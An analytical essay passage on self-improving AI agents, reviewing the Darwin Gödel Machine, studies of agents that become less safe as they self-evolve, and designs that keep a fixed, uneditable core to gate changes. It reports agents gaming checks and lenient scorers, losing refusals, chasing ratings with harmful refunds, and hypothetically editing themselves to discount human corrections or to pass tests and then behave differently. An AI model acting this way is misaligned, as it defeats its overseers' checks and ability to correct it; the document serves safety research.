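An agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, if neither has any children. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely. No agent's chance ever falls to zero unless it solves every task, so the machine can return to an old version after a promising line of changes fails. (The agents cannot edit the code that selects parents and maintains the archive.)

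### Scores and comparison runs

Zhang and colleagues ran the machine for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in six languages. They compared the machine with three weaker versions of itself:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
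| Always uses the highest-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the archive. When each agent could build only on the version just before it, a bad edit made later progress harder, and scores barely changed. In the full run on SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

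The run in which the starting agent made every edit tests whether an agent's improvement helps it make further improvements. Its agents became better at coding but never used that skill to make the next agent. The run still gained 19 of the 30 points that the full machine gained on SWE-bench, and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the improvement did not depend on the editor getting better. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without recursion. The remaining 10 or 11 points suggest that some of the improvement here was recursive, though the evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full machine on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost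 about $22,000, more than twice as much as either the run with a fixed editor or the run without an archive.

Choosing the best of many agents by their test scores also overstates how good the winner is, because its top score is partly luck. The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as before, but the best agent's score fell from 38.0% to 30.7%. Wei and colleagues point out more generally that selection on test scores does not by itself show that an improvement will carry over to new tasks, or that the agent has kept its old abilities. The same would be true of a designed agent that chose its rewrites by testing them.

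Some of the improvement carried over to a newer model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best scaffold from the SWE-bench run, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. But the best Polyglot scaffold raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. A scaffold that helps one model a great deal may barely help another, and it isn't obvious from the code which will happen.

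### What the archive shows

The archive records which agent produced which, and Zhang and colleagues published the line-by-line changes that led to their best agents. Most of these changes are easy to follow. One lets the agent view part of a file instead of all of it. Another has the agent replace a particular piece of text, which must appear only once, instead of overwriting the whole file. A third makes the agent try again if its answer changes no files other than tests.

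A programmer can find mistakes in this code by reading it. For example, the third change counts a file as a test file only if its path begins with "tests/" or "test_", or ends with "_test.py". It would therefore treat "app/tests/checks.py" as ordinary source code and accept an answer that changed only that file. No benchmark score would have revealed this mistake.

Reading the code tells a person much less about how the whole agent will behave, because the scaffold only provides tools and instructions, and the agent's behavior also depends on how the model uses them. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same editing feature led to very different scores. Agents often lost even the basic ability to edit code after a rewrite. The machine's tests showed that only 51.3% of the agents in the full SWE-bench run could still do so. In the run with a fixed editor and the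 run without an archive, the figure was 32.5%.

The archive also contains little information about behaviour that the benchmarks don't measure. Zhang and colleagues monitored the changes and report no evidence of harmful behaviour, but they warn that repeated self-modification could produce complex logic that people can't interpret. In a separate experiment with a different scoring rule, one variant scored well by defeating a check instead of doing what the check was meant to ensure.

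Related systems leave a record that is harder to use, or let the agent change more of itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which came after the Darwin machine, rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own scaffold while working on a task, and Gödel Agent changes itself by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program while it runs. Unless such a system logs every replacement, the files its designers wrote no longer describe the running program. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a newer system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

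### When the model trains itself

A coding score doesn't measure whether an agent still refuses harmful requests after it has changed. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes agents that update their model's weights from agents that change only their memory, tools or interface. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that both kinds can become less safe. People have a much better chance of seeing why an agent became less safe if its weights are fixed.

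SEAgent, which operates a computer as a person would, is an example of the first kind. A curriculum generator sets it increasingly difficult tasks, and the agent trains on its own attempts. Shao and colleagues tested the published weights from before and after this training on 140 of the 492 tasks in RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. The unsafe completion rate, or how often the agent carries out an unsafe action, rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. After training, the agent followed some harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

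If the tasks are independent, the rise of 15.8 points has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it is probably not due to chance. Training could also have made the agent better at finishing tasks of every kind, including unsafe ones. To allow for this, Shao and colleagues also asked another language model to judge whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, whether or not it succeeded. By this measure, the results were worse after training in most categories of risk, but not all. If the judging model was reliable, greater skill is therefore unlikely to fully explain the rise.

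SEAgent became less safe while it trained itself, but ordinary training might have had the same effect. Qi and colleagues had already reported that fine-tuning, or further training on new data, can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it to. The study did not compare SEAgent with an agent that people had trained for just as long on tasks they chose.

In another training method, Absolute Zero, one model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues tested the models' safety every 10 steps during 200 steps of training and found that it declined gradually, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

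This resembles Yudkowsky's worry about errors that accumulate over many rewrites, but the cause is specific to trained models. The same weights encode both a model's coding skill and its tendency to refuse, so training that improves its coding can damage its refusals without anyone noticing. In the register agent, by contrast, the search and the check were separate pieces of code, so rewriting the search could not accidentally weaken the check.

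### When only the scaffold changes

An agent can start accepting more harmful requests even if its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent called SE-Agent work on 50 software problems for three rounds and write notes on the strategies it had learned. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% without the notes and 54.4% with them. Its rate of producing working malicious code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because many of its other answers were incomplete or wrong.

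The notes may not explain the whole fall in refusals. Before the change, the agent's instructions were one sentence telling it to be a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards they also included a long passage about successful software projects and advice to learn from them. The experiment did not test an equally long passage of unrelated text, so the prompt's length or its focus on getting work done might explain part of the fall. Adding a warning that the notes were for reference only, and that the agent must decide for itself, raised refusals to 66.9%. Such a large effect from wording suggests that the weakness lies in how the model responds to its prompt. A designed agent with a separate rule against writing malicious code would not lose that rule when given notes about software.

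In another experiment, a simulated customer service agent stored each conversation in its memory along with the customer's rating. Its behaviour stayed stable for about 50 rounds and then suddenly became much worse. Shao and colleagues found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to offer refunds to get more high ratings. Because the memory was readable, they could trace the change to that one incident, which they could not have done if the change had been in the weights.

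The researchers found the same tendency in tests with memories that they wrote themselves. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the customer or the business in more than 60% of 40 cases. Without the memories, none of the models did so. But in the customer service cases, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more. A designed agent that maximized this score would also have learned to give refunds, so the results partly reflect a badly chosen goal.

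The clearest case of readable code with an unexpected effect involved AFlow, a system that searches for better ways to organise an agent's work. AFlow started with an agent that wrote an answer in a single step, and tried to improve its performance on harmless programming problems. It settled on a version that made three separate attempts and then chose the best. This version refused 5.6% of malicious requests, down from 36.3%, though nothing about its design looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step tended to pick more detailed answers, even when the details made them more harmful.

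Anyone who read the code with refusals in mind, including the designers, could have predicted a large fall in the refusal rate with a simple calculation. Suppose each of the three attempts independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step picks a refusal only if it has no other answer. The agent then refuses only when all three attempts are refusals, which has a probability of 0.363³, or about 4.8%. This is close to the measured 5.6%, though the match may be partly luck, since three attempts by the same model are not really independent.

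In designed agents too, any safeguard that works only some of the time becomes weaker if the agent tries several times and keeps the attempt that got through. Repeated attempts don't weaken a proof that covers every action. For example, if the register agent ran three searches instead of one and passed the chosen pair to its original check, it would still never write a wrong pair.

Agents that write their own tools pose a related problem. Shao and colleagues gave agents based on eight models a harmless task that might lead them to write a tool, such as unpacking an archive of files, followed by a similar task where careless code could cause harm. The agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. In some cases the tool itself was faulty, while in others the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Reading the tool's code would have revealed only the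 first kind of mistake. (This experiment had no measurement from before the agents could write tools, so it shows that the tools were risky but not that safety had fallen.)

None of these agents acted only on proofs, so the experiments don't test the Löbian obstacle. They also measure refusals and unsafe actions, not an agent's goals. But they do show that a successor can largely lose a property that designers measured in the first agent, after changes that weren't meant to affect it.

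### Whether people can still review the changes

Readable code helps only if someone reads it. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, fewer than six a day, which is few enough for a small team to examine. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand because the model that suggested improvements could see the benchmark's private tests and might have passed the answers on to the agents. They found no sign of this.

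Software companies produce far more code than this, and AI systems now write much of it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the company's own and covers merged code in general, so it doesn't show how much of the code was part of Claude's own scaffold or helped to train its successors. It also doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the code.

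The figure still suggests how much more work reviewers could face. If people kept writing as much code as before and Claude wrote 80% of the total, there would be five times as much to review, and the same number of reviewers could give each line only a fifth of the attention. They could use AI to help, but they would then be relying on another model that they could not read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) examined this problem. It found that the revert rate, which measures how often developers undo a change after accepting it, stayed flat. This seems reassuring at first, since developers would probably undo a larger share of changes if reviewers had begun to let through many more obvious faults.

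But developers can only undo a change if they notice the fault. A rewrite that made an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests might pass every test of its coding ability and stay in place for months, as AFlow's three attempts could have done if nobody had tested for refusals. The number of faults can also grow while the share of changes that developers undo stays flat, since 2% is 20 out of 1,000 changes but 100 out of 5,000. This may be acceptable in exchange for faster work on software where mistakes are easy to reverse. It is less acceptable for an agent's safeguards, where a single bad change can affect every later version that inherits it.

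## Keeping part of the agent fixed, and checking every change

Designers can put an agent's safeguards where the agent cannot edit them, to prevent one bad edit from affecting every later version. Most of the system can still change, but a fixed core checks each modification before it takes effect. The register agent's check and the verifier in the theory of tiling agents are both cores of this kind, and Weaver proposed a similar restriction in 2013. Several researchers have since tried to build such a core for agents based on language models, or to prove what it could guarantee.

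### Grading code that the agent cannot edit

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that looks for better solutions to problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller circuit for a given task. The software has two parts, a genome and a kernel. The agent may edit all of the genome, which contains prompts, tools and notes on past lessons. It cannot write to the kernel, which contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the archive of earlier versions and the spending limits. Ganesan's rule is that anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel.

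An edit to the genome takes effect only if it passes the kernel's gate:

- It changes at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and leaves every kernel file identical to the last byte.
- The new version's score drops by no more than 0.03, both on the tasks used to develop the edit and on tasks held back from it.
- The new version costs at most 1.5 times as much to run.
- If the score rises by more than 0.3, a person reviews the edit first, since such a large gain may mean that something is wrong with the test.

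The gate can establish with near certainty that an edit has not changed the scoring code, using a simple byte-by-byte comparison of files. It can establish much less about the agent's abilities. It compares each version only with the one before it, so 20 edits in a row could each lower the score by 0.03, for a total loss of 0.6. In Wei and colleagues' analysis, the losses allowed at each step also add up over the whole series.

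The gate has so far evaluated only one edit that the system derived from its own experience. The edit raised the score on the first set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the score on the held-back tasks at 1.000, but the gate rejected it because it made the agent 2.02 times as expensive. All the machine's discoveries therefore came from the genome it started with, so they don't show whether the kernel can keep an agent reliable through many rewrites.

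The kernel also scores the agents' solutions to research problems, and there its weaknesses were clearer. Without altering any scoring code, agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one iteration. Ganesan admits that two of the human-written verifiers were exploitable for a full iteration before they were fixed. In another run, an agent setting up a new task wrote the task's scoring range backwards, so a record-breaking solution would have scored lower than the one it improved on. None of the kernel's checks caught the mistake. Making the grading code unchangeable stops the agent from tampering with it, but also preserves any errors already in it.

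### A budget for wrong decisions

A gate with a good test can still accept a bad edit by luck. If each useless edit has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 useless edits will pass is 99.4%. The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues described in *SGM* (2025), sets a limit on the total risk instead. Its designers choose an error budget δ, such as 5%, and give the kth test a share αₖ of it. If no test has more than an αₖ chance of passing an edit that isn't an improvement, then

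P(the gate ever accepts such an edit) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry that errors add up over many rewrites, because the total chance of error stays below 5% however many edits the agent proposes.

A group at JPMorgan Chase built on this idea in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026). Their system, SEA, has no fixed number of edits, so its shares have to shrink fast enough for an endless list to add up to δ. The kth share is

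δₖ = δ / (3.39 × k × (ln(k + 1))²).

With a budget of 5%, the shares are as follows:

| Test | Largest allowed chance of a wrong acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1st | 3.1% |
| 2nd | 0.61% |
| 10th | 0.026% |
| 100th | 0.0007% |

Later edits need stronger evidence, but the amount of testing required grows slowly. In a typical test, the number of tasks needed to confirm a gain of a given size grows with the logarithm of 1/δₖ, so the 100th edit needs about 3.4 times as many tasks as the first.

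"Anytime-valid" means that the gate can check the results after every task and stop at any point. With an ordinary test, stopping as soon as the results look good makes a wrong acceptance much more likely. One solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each task that the new version will do better, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the edit were no improvement. If the edit is no improvement, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The gate can therefore accept an edit as soon as the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of accepting one that is no improvement.

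In SEA, the fixed part includes the whole base language model. The system can adjust how often it uses each of several short strategy instructions, and it can edit the harness. A separate controller holds the gates, the budget and a record of every decision. To judge a harness edit, it runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, calculates a cautious estimate of the gain, and subtracts an allowance because a changed agent may run into different situations. If the evidence is too weak, it keeps the old version.

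The group tested SEA on 52 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5.5 as the base model, it solved 34 of them, compared with 29 when the researchers kept the scaffolding but turned off the methods for improving it. With GLM 5.2, it solved 28 with those methods on and 24 with them off. But these results provide almost no evidence about the gate on harness edits, because the researchers had switched it off in the full system. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other scheduled methods combined.

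When they ran that gate by itself, it accepted no edits, so the agent kept the same configuration as in the control run. Yet it solved 36 problems, so two runs of effectively the same agent differed by seven problems, more than the gain of five that the group attributes to its methods. Each result comes from a single run, so the gain could easily be chance.

The guarantee is also incomplete. Each statistical tool in SEA has a published proof, but the group calls it an open conjecture that the guarantees still hold when the agent influences its own data and proposes its own edits. Even a valid certificate covers only the comparison it was made for. In the Statistical Gödel Machine, the certificate does not compare everything the agent would do after accepting an edit with everything it would do otherwise. Schmidhuber's original machine had to prove that an edit was better by this fuller comparison,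 which is one reason its proofs were so hard to find.

Wei and colleagues give a simpler rule that requires new test tasks in every round. Suppose an agent considers up to K revisions in each of T rounds and tests them on m new tasks per round. To keep the total chance of accepting a harmful revision below δ, it accepts one only if its measured gain is greater than

√(2 ln(KT/δ)/m).

With 10 revisions a round, 100 rounds, 1,000 tasks per round and a δ of 5%, a revision has to look more than 14 percentage points better. Detecting a one-point gain would take about 198,000 new tasks per round. If the agent reuses old tasks, its revisions may come to depend on the peculiarities of those tasks, and this guarantee no longer applies.

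### Limiting what the agent can become

Reusing a test is particularly risky when an agent has many possible successors. If an agent gives a test of 20 yes-or-no questions to a million successors that answer at random, it will more likely than not find one that gets all 20 right, even though that successor has only an even chance on the next question. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask how much freedom an agent can have before success on past data stops being evidence about new data.

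Their answer depends on capacity, or how many different patterns a family of models can fit. One standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models in the family can label in every possible way.

For example, suppose the points lie on a line between −1 and 1, and each is labelled plus or minus. A model is a polynomial, and its prediction is the polynomial's sign. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so this family can produce all four possible labellings of two points but can't label three points plus, minus, plus. Its capacity is therefore 2. A polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, so the capacity is d + 1. With degree 9, some polynomial fits any ten labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit to those ten points doesn't help predict the label of an eleventh.

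Now suppose the agent can raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility on the data it has. Each step may look like an improvement, but without a limit the capacity can grow forever. Wang and colleagues combine the models from every family the agent could reach under its rule for accepting edits. They prove that a general learning guarantee survives if and only if this combined family has finite capacity. The guarantee is that, for any chosen accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough for the agent to get that close to the best model in the family with that confidence, whatever process generates the data.

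The proof applies standard results about the VC dimension to the combined family. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension if it is finite, but no number is enough for every possible source of data if it is infinite. Limiting the VC dimension of each successor's family separately would not work, because an agent that can choose freely among all families containing a single model can fit anything, even though each of those families has a VC dimension of 0.

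An agent on fixed hardware cannot have infinite capacity. B bits of memory can store at most 2^B different programs, so the capacity is at most B. For an agent with one gigabyte of editable code, this limit is 8 billion. A learning guarantee then exists, but the agent may never see enough examples for it to matter, so designers need the capacity to be small compared with the amount of data.

The two-gate rule of Wang and colleagues is designed to ensure this. Before anyone looks at the validation data, designers fix a large family of permitted models whose capacity is no more than a chosen limit. They also calculate a margin ε such that, with high probability, the measured error of every model in the family is within ε of its true error. The agent may then make an edit only if it passes both gates:

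- Capacity: every model the agent could use after the edit belongs to the permitted family.
- Validation: the measured error falls by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest real improvement that designers want.

Suppose ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1. An edit must then lower the measured error by 5 points, for example from 20% to 15%. In the worst case the old error was really 18% and the new one is 17%, which is still an improvement of one point. Since ε covers the whole permitted family at once, the agent can reuse the same validation data for any number of edits.

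The drawback is that the agent can make only a limited number of edits. If its true error starts at 20% and the best permitted model has an error of 5%, it can make at most 15 improvements of one percentage point each, far fewer than the billion rewrites Yudkowsky had in mind. The validation gate would also reject a rewrite that made the agent ten times faster without making it more accurate.

Wang and colleagues assume that all the data come from the same unchanging source, which is unlikely for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. They also accept that modern neural networks often work well despite having far more capacity than worst-case theory would allow. Exceeding the limit therefore removes a guarantee but doesn't mean the agent will fail. The rule also protects only the agent's ability to learn, so an agent can stay within the limit, predict the world accurately and still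 use its predictions to do harm.

### Changes that carry proofs

Programming languages had a version of this problem long before language models. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and in a reflective language a running program can inspect and change its own interpreter. This makes such programs difficult to reason about. Normally a programmer can replace 2 + 2 with 4 without changing what the program does, but a program that can inspect its own text could behave differently after the change. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) cites Mitchell Wand's result that, in one such setting, two pieces of code are interchangeable only if they are identical apart from the names of their variables.

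Amin's solution lets a program change its interpreter only if the change comes with a proof. Any person or program, including a language model, can propose the change and write the proof. A small, trusted program called a proof kernel then checks the proof. This applies the division between suggester and verifier to changes in the rules that run the program.

In Amin's example, the editable part is the rule for applying one thing to others. The expression (+ 1 2) applies addition to 1 and 2 and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) normally has no meaning, because 2 is not an operation. One proposed change makes a number at the front act as a multiplier, while another doubles every numerical result:

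| Expression | Original rule | Numbers multiply | Results double |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+ 1 2) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2 3 4) | error | 24 | error |

Amin's gate requires a proof that each change is a conservative extension, which roughly means that everything that worked before still gives the same result. The first change meets this condition, so the gate accepts it. The second does not, so no valid proof exists and the gate rejects it. If each new version preserves what the previous one could do, the latest version preserves what the original could do. This guarantee holds through any number of changes, even if nobody can follow the resulting code.

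This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the kernel checks each proof when it arrives, so no version of the program has to prove in advance that all the proofs from later versions will be correct.

But the guarantee covers only old behaviour. Where the original program gave an error, a conservative extension can do anything, including something dangerous. The condition also blocks some useful repairs. If the original program adds two numbers incorrectly, the gate will reject the correction because it changes a result. Designers can choose a different condition, but then they need to work out what it preserves. Amin's short paper demonstrates the idea on a small interpreter, and does not measure how often language models can write the proofs that a more complicated system would need.

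### Improving the core

An agent with a fixed core can't improve that core, even when it has found a better version. If the core is only a correct proof checker, the agent loses little, because a rewrite could make the checker faster or simpler but not more correct. The loss can be considerable if the core contains more than that.

The Infinity Machine is evidence of this. Its agents drew their general approach to each problem from a list of strategies that the system could not edit. Ganesan replaced the strategies for mathematics by hand, and the next session produced one of the machine's main results. Ganesan concludes that the most important changes to the harness came from the operator, not the system. One reply is that only the agent has to be prevented from changing the core, so people can still improve it. This works as long as people understand the system well enough to know what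 to change.

Freezing the base model is a much bigger restriction. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses the same division as SEA, with a fixed language model and editable prompts, tools and code. SEA's gates can only select among things its base model can already do, and 10 of the 52 test problems went unsolved in every configuration with GPT-5.5. The readable part of SEA is the controller around the model, not the frozen model itself.

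Amin would let the program change the gate too. The interpreter in the example has several levels, each running the one below, and a change to the gate at one level has to pass the gate one level up. This gives the program more freedom, but with any finite number of levels, something at the top has to stay fixed or be changed by people.

Wang and colleagues face the same regress. An agent that gains from growing beyond the capacity limit also gains from weakening the gate that enforces it. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to the gate to preserve the limit, but they do not claim to have solved the problem. The third option is easier if a fixed program can test directly whether a new gate still enforces the limit, because the agent can then replace its gate any number of times. But if the old gate has to approve a new gate that will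 act on its own proofs, the Löbian obstacle returns.

### What the gate does not measure

A gate can reject only the kinds of harm its designers described. AFlow's change from one attempt to three would have passed any gate that measured only programming ability, although it made the agent refuse far fewer malicious requests. Proof doesn't remove this problem, since it can only show that a modification meets the stated condition.

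Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, warn that a self-modifying agent may keep behaving well in tests while it becomes harder to correct. They describe an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits itself to give the corrections less weight. If each edit halved that weight, a correction would have less than a thousandth of its original effect after ten edits. The agent's scores may have risen every time, so nobody would notice the problem until they tried to change its behaviour.

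Designers could also test for this by giving the agent a batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes, as Wang and colleagues suggest. They also propose reserving some of the agent's capacity to learn, so that ordinary training can't use it up. Their evidence for the danger comes from theory and a small artificial experiment, and they do not claim to have found it in a deployed system. But the example supports a wider objection, because designers can test for a harm only after someone has thought of it.

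A stronger reply is to specify what the agent may do and forbid everything else. The register agent's check allowed only pairs that solve the puzzle, so it didn't need a list of the ways to lose $1,000. Amin's gate similarly rejects any change without a proof that old results stay the same. But such a gate also rejects many harmless changes. It is practical when designers can describe acceptable behaviour exactly, which they can do for arithmetic but not yet for most of what people want from a general-purpose agent.

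### Compilers, hardware and axioms

Even a core that people have read line by line depends on other things, including the compiler that translates its source code into instructions for the machine. A compiler can change what the program does. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds the same trick to the new copy. Someone who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong, even though every new compiler would keep adding the back door.

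Researchers can reduce this risk by proving that a compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. The designers then have to trust the proof checker and the mathematical description of the machine instead of the whole compiler. Researchers have written such a proof for CakeML, a language from which Amin borrows a proof method.

Hardware faults need a different remedy, such as running the same check on three machines and taking the majority answer. If each machine has an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving the wrong answer, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. This does not help if all three have the same design fault. The agent must also be unable to get past the boundary around the core. In the Infinity Machine, agents work in isolated environments that contain none of the kernel's files. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape, but did not search the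 logs systematically for one.

Designers also have to assume that the axioms are consistent, because by Gödel's second theorem a proof kernel can't prove this from the axioms themselves. If the core stays fixed, they at least take this risk only once, however many proofs the kernel accepts.

### Is a fixed meta-level enough?

When Demski invited researchers to join his work on tiling, one reader asked whether it would be better to avoid full self-modification. The reader suggested assuming a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that never changes but is general enough to produce a very powerful AI. This might make it easier to prove, or at least argue convincingly, that the AI would end up with the properties its designers want. Today's deep learning fits the description, because its training algorithm stays fixed.

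Demski mainly objected that the important decisions may not happen at the fixed level. If people don't know what algorithm a network has learned, they can't rule out that it contains something like an agent with its own views about self-improvement. Such an agent might try to build a successor or get around the gate, even though the training algorithm included no way to do either. He also thought that a proof about what the system eventually settles on would be little help, since any interesting learning system would take too long to settle.

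The reader replied that a good enough guarantee for the whole system would cover these inner agents, by showing that they are too limited to start improving themselves. The reader expected this to be very hard and doubted that people would work out how to set up such training within two decades. Neither of them described a way to obtain the guarantee.

In the invitation, Demski had given another reason to study tiling. If an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it and must make sure it never gets the chance. He therefore thought it wise to build safeguards that an AI would choose to keep, even if nobody planned to let it modify itself. This approach is compatible with fixed levels, which Demski did not reject altogether. He hoped for designs that researchers could broadly agree on and that companies would adopt, perhaps because of regulation.

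A fixed core is most convincing when it works regardless of what the rest of the agent is trying to do, as the register agent's check does. Demski's objection is stronger when the gate relies on test scores, because an inner agent that understood the tests could pass them and behave differently later.
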